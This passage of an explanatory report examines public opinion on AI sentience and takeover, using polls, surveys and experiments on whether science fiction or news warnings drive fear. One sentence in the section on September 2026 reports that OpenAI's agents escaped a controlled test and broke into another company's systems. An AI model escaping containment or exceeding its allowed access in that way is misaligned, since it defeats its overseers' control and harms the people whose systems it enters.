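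The studies also asked different questions. Gray and Wegner asked people how they felt about one particular machine. Pauketat and colleagues described one machine and then asked whether AI in general might harm people, as Złotowski and colleagues did with robots. Someone could find a frightened supercomputer creepy without thinking that it, or any other computer, would hurt anyone. To compare the two reactions properly, researchers would have to ask the same people both questions about the same machine.

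The same machine can provoke both reactions. HAL in *2001* is dangerous while it controls the ship, but it may be more unnerving later, when it can no longer hurt anybody and says it is afraid.

### How many people think AI can already feel?

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey has asked US adults about sentient AI since 2021. According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), in 2023 about one adult in five thought some existing AI was sentient, and one in ten thought ChatGPT was.

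This can be consistent with Ladak and colleagues' finding that people, on average, rate ChatGPT about the same as a rock. A minority could believe that ChatGPT has feelings while most people give it a score near zero.

Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis report that by late 2024, 17% of respondents thought sentient AI already existed. Only 45% said it did not, and 38% were not sure. Among the Prolific users, who had more experience with AI, 11% thought it existed and 64% thought it did not. People who use AI more may become more sceptical, but the two groups also differed in education, politics and religion.

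In the main AIMS survey, support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Support was higher, at 69%, in a supplementary survey in 2023. That same year, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. So sentience worries people roughly as much as superhuman intelligence does, if not more.

However, people may support a ban for reasons other than fear, such as not wanting machines to suffer or finding the idea unnatural. The percentages also leave out everyone who had no opinion.

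In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked about danger more directly. In May 2024, they surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers, using "subjective experience" to cover both consciousness and sentience. The researchers, whose forecasts Schwitzgebel cites, had all published at leading conferences.

| Question | US adults | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
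| Chance that AI had subjective experience in 2024 (median) | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that it will by 2034 (median) | 30% | 25% |
| Chance that it will by 2100 (median) | 60% | 70% |
| AI with subjective experience is more dangerous to humanity than AI without | 59% agreed, 14% disagreed | 46% agreed, 25% disagreed |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% agreed, 31% disagreed | 17% agreed, 59% disagreed |

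The first three rows show the probability a typical person gave for conscious AI, not the share of people who expect it. The researchers' mean for 2100 was 61%, lower than their median.

The two groups had fairly similar expectations about when machines might have experiences, but the researchers were less inclined to think that having experiences would make machines dangerous. Nearly half of the researchers still thought it would, and they may be right, since feelings could give a capable machine a new motive. Both groups were divided on whether such machines would behave more morally towards people.

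Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for a government ban than the AIMS survey did, with 31% of the public agreeing and 41% disagreeing. Leaving out people who took neither side, as the AIMS figures do, would raise support only to about 43% (31/72). The same calculation for the statement that developers should never choose to build sentient AI gives 57% (41/72), which is close to the AIMS results. Many people may want sentient AI not to exist but be less sure that governments should forbid it. The wording affects the answers, so neither survey can give an exact figure for how many people would support a real law.

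### Why essays may begin with sentience

Popular stories about a takeover often begin when a machine becomes sentient, although its goals and abilities would matter more directly. The experiments and surveys suggest some reasons for this, but only by inference, because none of the researchers studied magazine essays or their writers.

The main reason may be that the word "sentient" already suggests much of the rest of the story. People in the second pilot study included free will and self-awareness in sentience, and people who read that Corion could feel also assumed that it could make its own decisions. A writer who says that a machine has become sentient may therefore not need to explain where its goals came from. Calling the machine autonomous suggests less, since people are slower to assume that an independent machine has feelings.

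Many people also connect experience with ability. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as well as a human therapist or judge, or to write a complex book. To someone who believes this, a machine that gains subjective experience also becomes much more capable. Most researchers did not think experience was necessary for any of the abilities on the list.

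Finally, a machine with feelings is unnerving before it has done anything, which helps a writer who has to hold readers' attention from the first paragraph. It is harder to write an exciting story about a program that quietly gets permission to manage the payroll.

There is some evidence against this explanation. The researchers interviewed by Popular Science in 2004 worried mostly about robots that make their own decisions, and the article was alarming even though no machine in it became sentient. Writers may also begin with sentience because earlier writers did. To test the explanation, researchers could give people the same takeover story with two different beginnings, one in which the machine becomes sentient and one in which somebody gives it a badly chosen goal, and ask which seems more frightening and which seems more likely.

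## How many people fear a takeover?

In 2026, between about a quarter and almost three quarters of Americans said they feared that AI could end humanity, depending on the question. Most of them seem to worry more about other dangers, such as losing their jobs. Pollsters rarely ask about a takeover directly, so the evidence comes mainly from questions about extinction, human control and dependence.

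### "Almost certainly" and "somewhat concerned"

The research firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. These percentages are shares of people, so they can't be compared with the experts' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe.

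Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a higher figure later that month. Asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% of Americans said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, or 73% in all.

People can be concerned about something without expecting it, just as many insure their house against fire but few expect it to burn down. The words "could potentially threaten" also make the question easy to agree with, because a threat may come to nothing. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from late 2024 in which only 36% were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the ...". Some of that gap may reflect a real change in opinion over two years, but the wording probably explains a good part of it.

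The figures are lower when people are asked how likely or how great the danger is. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In October, 33% of Americans told ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that the risk of this was high (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

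| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concern that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico (in The Express Tribune), September | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Same poll | Same question | 37% significant or almost certain |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos (in The Pulse of NH), October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |
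| The Argument (in Jain), May to June | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, September | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain |

The three middle results, 37%, 33% and 27%, are fairly close given how much the wording varies. So about a third of Americans seem to think human extinction from AI is a serious possibility, and many more are uneasy about it.

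The 17% figure warrants more caution. The Politico poll's margin of error, 2.2 percentage points, covers only chance differences in who ends up in the sample. It doesn't cover people who click answers carelessly, and even a few of them can inflate the share choosing an extreme answer. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong in polls that anyone can sign up for. In one of them, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center asked people it had recruited at random the same question, 3% agreed.

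But careless clicking probably isn't the whole explanation. Public First asked the same question in five other countries, and across all six an average of 12% answered "almost certainly", according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). If the United States was at 17%, the other five averaged about 11%. Some respondents in Canada and France presumably click carelessly too, so something else must account for at least part of the difference.

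### Extinction is not the same as a takeover

Somebody who tells Quinnipiac that they fear for human survival may be thinking of terrorists using AI rather than a takeover. People could use AI to kill a great many others, for example with a new disease, without any machine gaining power. A takeover by machines could also leave everybody alive.

Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried about misuse.

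About eight in ten Americans told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how many expect to lose control, since people can want a safeguard against something they don't expect to happen.

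In the ABC poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Of the poll questions, this one comes closest to passive loss of control, although some respondents may have been thinking of people who rely on chatbots for everyday choices.

### What worries people more

People may agree with a pollster's description of a danger they had never thought about before. To find out what they already worry about, a pollster has to let them answer in their own words, as Pew did in 2021 with people who were more concerned than excited about AI. According to its report "AI and Human Enhancement" (2022), 19% gave the loss of jobs as their main reason for concern, 16% gave surveillance, hacking or privacy, and only 8% mentioned AI becoming too powerful or outsmarting people. The survey took place a year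 before ChatGPT, so the answers could be quite different now.

Making people choose between issues also distinguishes strong worry from polite agreement. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought AI would probably end humanity, but only 6% put it among their two most important issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, about 2% thought extinction likely and included it.

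It is odd to expect the end of the world but rank it below an issue like the price of groceries. Some voters may not really believe their answer. Others may think the danger is far off, or that they can't do anything about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that his main concern was losing jobs like his own to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator* and said he had no way to control what happened.

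In polls that list several dangers, extinction usually ranks near the bottom. The ABC poll gives the clearest ranking because respondents rated how risky each outcome was.

| Possible result of the growth of AI | Americans who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappearing | 65% |
| People losing the ability to decide things without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
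| Human extinction | 33% |

YouGov found a similar order of concerns in March 2026 when it asked Americans about technology in general instead of AI. In that poll, 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 41% about a technology ending the human race. In an earlier YouGov poll, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 44% for AI and 25% for an alien invasion.

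British surveys also find a lot of concern about everyday harms. The Office for National Statistics (2026) asked how AI might make people's lives worse, and 81% chose difficulty telling whether news is fake, 77% the use of their data without consent and 63% cybercrime. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) describes an April survey of over 4,500 people. Seven in ten of the public were worried about AI's economic effects, and six in ten thought it would destroy more jobs than it created. One in five expected it to cause civil unrest.

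In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, slightly more than the share worried about the economy. The findings above therefore don't establish that Britons fear unemployment more than extinction. Rankings are only reliable when they come from a single poll that uses the same kind of question for each danger.

### Has the fear grown?

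A British survey from before ChatGPT provides a baseline. For "Scary Robots" (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal questioned a representative sample of just over a thousand people on eight common stories about AI, four hopes and four matching fears.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI helps people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose what makes them human |
| Ease: AI does the work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more |
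| Gratification: AI provides company and pleasure | Alienation: people prefer machines to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns its power on people |

Only one of the eight stories, AI making life easier, produced more excitement than concern. Even some of the hopes worried people, which makes sense for dominance, since it matters a lot who dominates. Stories about automation were the best known, followed by those about AI becoming more powerful than humans.

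Asked what AI was, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% thought it meant robots. Some of the people who feared an uprising in 2019 may therefore have been picturing robot soldiers. More people have now used a chatbot, so people asked the same question today might picture something else.

Nobody seems to have repeated those eight questions every year, but Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The table uses figures from its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

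| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase came between December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and August 2023. Concern then stayed level for three years while AI became far more capable. Young adults are an exception. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that concern among people under 30 was still rising and had reached 55%.

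Other polls show a more recent rise. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. A similar measure in Gallup's poll with Bentley University rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, Semafor reports.

Roser compared five polls that recruited people at random, including Pew's, Quinnipiac's and Gallup's, and found more negative than positive views in every one. The size of the gap depends heavily on whether people can choose a middle answer. Only 9% gave the positive answer in the Pew and Gallup polls, which offered a middle answer, compared with as many as 42% in the other polls. But somebody who is more concerned than excited about AI may be thinking of homework or electricity bills, so none of these polls measures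 how many people fear a takeover.

### Why do richer countries worry more?

Pew's survey of 37 countries found that people in high-income countries worry much more about AI, including its effects on jobs and inequality, than people in middle-income ones. The Hindustan Times (2026) suggests that people in poorer countries may worry less because they have heard less about AI. India, for example, ranked 34th of the 37 countries in the share of people who had heard or read a lot about it, and Indians were less worried than people in middle-income countries as a whole. In the United States, awareness and concern have both risen since 2022.

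This is plausible, but the correlation doesn't prove it, because richer countries differ from poorer ones in many ways besides how much their people read about AI.

A separate survey by Gallup and Microsoft also covered 37 countries. According to The Insider, people who use AI more often tend to trust it more and be more optimistic about its future. But Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

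Both findings can be true. Suppose that in a rich country, 80% of people use AI, and 40% of users and 20% of non-users are optimistic. In a poorer country, only 20% use it, but 80% of users and 60% of non-users are optimistic. Users are more optimistic in both places, but overall, 36% of people are optimistic in the rich country and 64% in the poorer one. So something about the countries besides AI use must also affect optimism.

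404 Media, where Gault writes, suggested that Americans may be gloomy because AI enthusiasts and company employees keep telling them that the technology could kill everyone. The list of the most worried countries gives this some support. Besides the United States, it includes Britain, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and Malta, where English is an official language, and the Netherlands, where most people speak it, so people in all of them would hear the warnings early. But the only other places where negative feelings outweighed positive ones were Egypt and the Palestinian territories, which don't fit this explanation or the one about wealth. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior researcher at Gallup, said his team could not yet explain the pattern.

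Knowing more about AI may also affect different feelings differently, since a person can find a chatbot useful every day and still fear what later systems might do. In the 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% overall. YouGov's earlier poll found the same concern in 63% of people who used AI tools often and 37% of those who never did.

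### Did the warnings of September 2026 raise fear?

Warnings from inside the AI industry were big news in September 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's systems. Then Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives", and his former colleague Evan Hubinger published his estimate of the risk of extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading American companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea.

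Public First began its poll for Politico within days of the warnings, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) noted the timing. We can't tell whether the warnings produced the 63%, because neither this poll nor Quinnipiac's question about human survival comes with results for the same question from just before the warnings.

Fear was already common by then. In May and June, 27% of voters had said extinction was likely, and the previous December, 75% of Britons had said they were concerned about a threat to humanity. A few broader questions can be compared with earlier results.

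| Question | Before September | During or after September |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March | 53% |
| AI is developing too fast (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63% in February | 64% in October |

The Reuters/Ipsos comparison is the best of these because its two polls were only about a month apart. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% was the highest figure since the question began in March. The September poll had 1,277 people. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error for the change between them is:

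1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.038

That is 3.8 percentage points, so a rise of 3 points could easily be chance. The last row is even weaker evidence, because the two pollsters offered different answer options. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows that 16% chose "not sure". Leaving those people out would raise Pew's figure to 75% and turn the one-point rise into a fall.

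YouGov did describe a rise in worry that month. Its headlines from the weeks of the warnings include *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Even a clear rise would have several possible causes, since Americans were also arguing about data centres before an election in November.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. About half of respondents in the Politico poll thought the industry's leaders believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

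Whether people became more afraid may depend on their politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares September 2026 with 2023. Concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. President Trump has dismissed the warnings, which may have reassured some of his supporters. The increase among liberals could have happened at any time in those three years, so we can't attribute it to one month's news.

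## Does science fiction make people afraid of AI?

There is little evidence that science fiction makes most people afraid of AI, although it gives them vivid pictures of dangerous machines. People who watch a lot of it tend to support AI slightly more than others do. In experiments, reminders of killer robots have had little effect on the general public, while news headlines about AI catastrophes have had a small but clear effect.

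### What would count as evidence

People often claim that *The Terminator* taught the public to fear AI. Paul Scharre, who has written a book about autonomous weapons, is quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018) as struck by "how much the Terminator films influence debate" about them. He wonders whether people would fear such weapons at all if films had not prepared them to.

To support the claim that science fiction makes people afraid of AI, researchers would have to show that people saw the films first and became more afraid as a result. Finding that fans are more afraid than other people isn't enough, because people who already fear AI may choose to watch such films.

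The best test is an experiment that measures people's fear of AI, randomly assigns some of them to watch a science fiction film, and measures their fear again. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses this design with written material. People answered questions about AI, read one of several packets of text, and answered again. One packet contained articles about severe, large-scale dangers from AI. Researchers could do the same with films, although one evening in a laboratory can't reproduce the effect of hearing references to *The Terminator* for forty years.

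### Fans and non-fans

In March 2020, about 1,900 US adults answered a survey for University of Delaware researchers. The university's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) reports that 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted to do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch it.

That is the opposite of what the usual claim predicts, but it doesn't show that the films made anyone like AI. Someone who enjoys new technology may watch more science fiction and also support AI. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found no clear connection between viewing science fiction and support for AI after accounting for differences such as education, politics and how often people followed technology news.

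The survey also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 3% mentioned a takeover or the end of the world, and about 2% mentioned the Terminator or Skynet. Science fiction viewers were no more likely than other people to describe AI as dangerous or out of control, but people who followed technology news were.

Six months later, 1,205 of the same people answered again. This let Brewer and colleagues check whether viewing science fiction came before a change in attitude. Their result looks roughly like this, with support measured from 0 to 4:

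support in autumn = 0.48 × support in spring + 0.02 × science fiction viewing + 0.10 × technology news + other factors

The figure for science fiction has a margin of error of about 0.06 either way, so the true effect could easily be zero.

Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, fans of the genre scored 2.89, compared with 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. But fans who often talked about technology scored 1.77, compared with 2.65 for fans who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that menacing machines come up in conversation more than helpful ones. That is plausible, since people have less to say about a robot that worked. But nobody recorded the conversations, and the combinations explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in people's attitudes.

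The study could also detect only recent changes. If *The Terminator* frightened someone in 1984, that person's answers in March 2020 already reflected that fear. Support also does not rule out fear, because someone who is afraid of AI may still want the government to pay for research on it.

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a second American survey from spring 2020, which asked about a takeover directly. The survey gave 1,222 people a list of things AI might be able to do. About 19% said it could take over the world, far fewer than the 51% who said it could replace human jobs. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over.

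People's beliefs were more closely connected with whether they found the entertainment realistic. The table compares 455 people who thought entertainment media showed AI realistically with 175 who thought they did not.

| Belief about AI | Found portrayals realistic | Found them unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| It can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| It can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| It can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
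| I could feel affection for an AI* | 42% | 15% |
| I am optimistic about its future* | 83% | 64% |

*Leaving out people who took neither side.

People who found the portrayals realistic were more optimistic about AI, and more of them could imagine being fond of one. The difference in the first row is within the margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Nader and colleagues report a statistically significant link between views on realism and belief in a takeover, but it seems to come mainly from people with no opinion about realism, of whom only about 15% thought that AI could take over.

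Even a strong link would not show which came first. Someone who already expects machines to take over has good reason to call a film about it realistic.

Smaller studies of robots also give little support to the usual claim. In the preliminary results of *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, people who had seen more robot films felt more positive about robots, especially if they had seen *Wall-E*, *Moon* or *Bicentennial Man*. *Optimus Primed* found that the robot characters people remembered had little to do with their ideas of what a robot is.

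All these comparisons could hide a real effect, because people can know a film's story without seeing it. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," a student in Budapest said in an interview for *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026). Suppose the film raised fear by 10 points among people who saw it and by 8 points among people who only heard about it. A survey comparing the two groups would find a difference of just 2 points, even though the film had made both groups more afraid.

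### Experiments with killer robots

Political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects opinion about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They published the results in International Studies Quarterly and described them for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half of the sample answered these questions before giving an opinion on the weapons, so the films would be fresh in their minds. The other half gave their opinion first. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected people's opinions.

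Neither the reminder nor the name had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened this opposition only among the most devoted fans.

These fans don't necessarily contradict the ones in Delaware's survey, who liked AI more than other people did, because someone can want AI to help doctors without wanting it to decide whom to shoot.

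The reminder came before people gave their opinions, so this experiment is better evidence about cause than the surveys. But answering a question about a film is very different from watching one. With about 500 people in each half, the experiment could also have missed an effect smaller than about 6 percentage points.

When people explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or practical reasons. Carpenter concluded from an earlier survey that people fear the weapons themselves and not the phrase "killer robots", though the phrase seems to affect press coverage. But people don't always know where their fears come from, so their explanations can't rule out an influence from films.

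Pictures from films may have more effect when they match a message. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment within the Delaware survey. The researchers presented AI either as a source of progress or as a danger that could get out of control. They added pictures of friendly helper robots or of menacing machines such as Skynet and Ultron, the villain of an Avengers film. Support for AI was lowest among people who got the alarming text with the menacing pictures, and highest among those who got the hopeful text with the friendly pictures.

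Text alone can have very little effect. In a thesis at the same university, Obozintsev found that hopeful and alarming descriptions of AI hardly changed people's opinions, although people mentioned killer robots from films when they answered in their own words.

Psychologists have also shown some people a whole film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoids afterwards. This experiment is closer to ordinary film-watching, but a clearer understanding of humanoids doesn't imply more fear of them.

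### Other reasons to be afraid

There is better experimental evidence that warnings in the news change what people believe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some people read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about the harm AI does now or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

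The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are small, and the study does not show how long they last. But participants read the warnings before giving their ratings, and they rated the risk higher than the control group did. There is no comparable evidence for *The Terminator*.

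Warnings about AI also explain the timing of public concern better than films do. Most of the recent rise in Americans' concern about AI came in 2023, after ChatGPT's release and in the same year that leading scientists and company heads signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. *The Terminator* was nearly forty years old by then, so it can't explain the sudden rise by itself, though it may have made the new warnings easier to picture.

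Using AI may also affect fear, but not always in the same direction. In the Delaware survey, 63% of people who used voice assistants such as Siri supported developing AI, compared with 51% of those who didn't. But people who already liked AI may have been more willing to use voice assistants, and the comparison between science fiction fans and other people has the same problem.

Vicsek and Pinter's interviews suggest that experience with AI can compete with films in shaping how people imagine its future. They talked to 60 university students in Budapest who did not study science or technology, 30 before ChatGPT's release and 30 afterwards. The first group relied heavily on science fiction to imagine the future of AI. The second group relied more on what they had seen AI do, and worried more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Using ChatGPT convinced some students that the films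 were exaggerated, while others thought the films looked more realistic now that a machine could hold a fluent conversation.

Some people may fear the people in charge of AI more than the machines themselves. In the Delaware survey, 73% of Americans trusted university researchers to develop and use AI, 61% trusted technology companies and only 35% trusted the federal government. Deference to scientific authority was also much more strongly associated with support for AI than science fiction viewing was. Each extra point on a five-point scale of deference went with 0.27 points more support, compared with only 0.04 for each step up in viewing.

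That survey predates ChatGPT, but distrust has persisted. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general. Their strongest concern was that AI would have unintended consequences. Their views did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even though more people were using AI.

The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson argues that people fear robots because they fear each other, which goes deeper than distrust of a particular company. Her explanation fits *R.U.R.*, in which factory owners treat workers as equipment and the workers revolt. It also fits the poll in which more Americans worried about humans using AI to cause harm than about AI agents doing it on their own, although respondents may simply think human criminals are the more likely danger. If Richardson is right, people who distrust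 their neighbours should also be more afraid of robots, whatever films they have seen. A survey could test this by asking people how much they trust their neighbours and how much they fear robots.

These explanations can all be partly true. A person might distrust technology companies, hear a scientist's warning and picture Skynet, and no survey could measure exactly how much each contributed to their fear.

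### Different countries, different stories

If fiction shapes people's fears, fear of robots might differ between countries that tell different stories about them. Japan is the usual example, because one of its best-known robots, Astro Boy, is a hero who protects people.

It is hard to draw a conclusion about fear from this contrast. *Cross cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode et al., 2024) compares stories from France, India, Japan and the United States. It points out that researchers know fairly little about whether such stories influence the public, and that studies of public opinion on autonomous weapons usually cover only one country. A friendlier attitude in Japan could have many other causes, such as a shortage of workers or long experience with factory robots.

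Many countries also share the same stories. Vicsek and Pinter's Hungarian students talked about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*, a British television series, and none of them mentioned a Hungarian work. Yet concern about AI varies widely between countries and tends to be higher in rich ones. It is hard to attribute these differences to Hollywood films unless each country's audiences interpret them differently.

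### Does talk of a takeover distract people from present harms?

Some critics care more about what takeover stories make people ignore than about whether the stories frighten them. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made similar complaints. One said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

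*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this charge into steps. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful, which attracts investors, and the resulting excitement draws attention away from present harms. This requires the talk to cause the investment and the investment to cause the neglect of present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the talk and the investment, in which case the talk didn't cause the investment.

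Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments to test whether talk of extinction distracts ordinary people from AI's present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. If it does, people who have just read about extinction should be less concerned about those harms. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
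|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause a catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Still statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, they could expect about three false positives even if the headlines had no effect.

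Only one result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, but the difference just missed significance after the correction. The third experiment was a better test, because it had 4,800 people instead of 3,000 and asked each about every harm on the list instead of one chosen at random. The rating rose slightly in that experiment, and people thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

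So a few headlines about extinction don't seem to make people forget about present harms. However, the experiments used news, not films, and measured only immediate reactions. People can also rate every danger as serious, while a parliament has limited time and must choose which dangers to discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, accepting the evidence about individuals but saying that existential risk could still affect what institutions discuss, fund and regulate. It also cites researchers who think that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

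### Does the imagery make the danger look silly?

People who take a takeover seriously complain that killer robots make it sound like a joke. Vicsek and Pinter's interviews with 60 students give this some support. Six students thought science fiction was entirely unrealistic, and two thought it was highly realistic. Most thought that the films exaggerated a real problem, and they typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss some real concerns because they sound like film plots. A few students had become more positive about AI because they thought the films were so unfair to it.

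The interviewees were educated young people in one city, and interviews can't show how often a film makes someone dismiss a danger. But calling a danger "science fiction" is a useful way to dismiss it. When Emma Hoes announced her results online, she contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepted her finding but objected strongly to the phrase.

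In the public debate of 2026, people used science fiction imagery both to play down the danger of AI and to express worry about it. A Live Science opinion piece dismissed "an evil digital god" in its headline, while a truck driver who feared losing his job brought up *The Terminator*.

Campaigners may have a practical reason to choose other images. Philip Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), who include members of campaign organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public action. They say concern rises more when people hear about closer dangers, such as losing work or damage to mental health. Their argument is about how to persuade people and doesn't establish which danger is greater.

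### Using films to think about control

Films can also help people discuss machines that don't exist yet. Some of the Hungarian students treated science fiction as a thought experiment rather than a forecast, and said it raised important questions about control and dependence. Saying "like the Matrix" could replace a long explanation.

In 2020, New York City's police acquired robotic dogs from Boston Dynamics. According to Nader and colleagues, the dogs reminded many residents of "Metalhead", an episode of *Black Mirror* in which similar machines hunt people. City council members mentioned the resemblance when they criticised the police, and the contract ended in April 2021. Council members might have objected to police surveillance without the episode, but the comparison gave them a quick way to explain what worried them.

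In defence policy, the same films can support opposite conclusions. Reynolds (2023) describes how General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" in 2016 to raise a question about control, namely how people would know what an armed, intelligent machine was thinking. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster, a question that could encourage the country to build such weapons first.

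Reynolds worries that both versions draw attention away from less dramatic military AI, such as software that analyses data and helps people choose targets. A commander can use this software without any robots, and the resulting decisions can still kill people.

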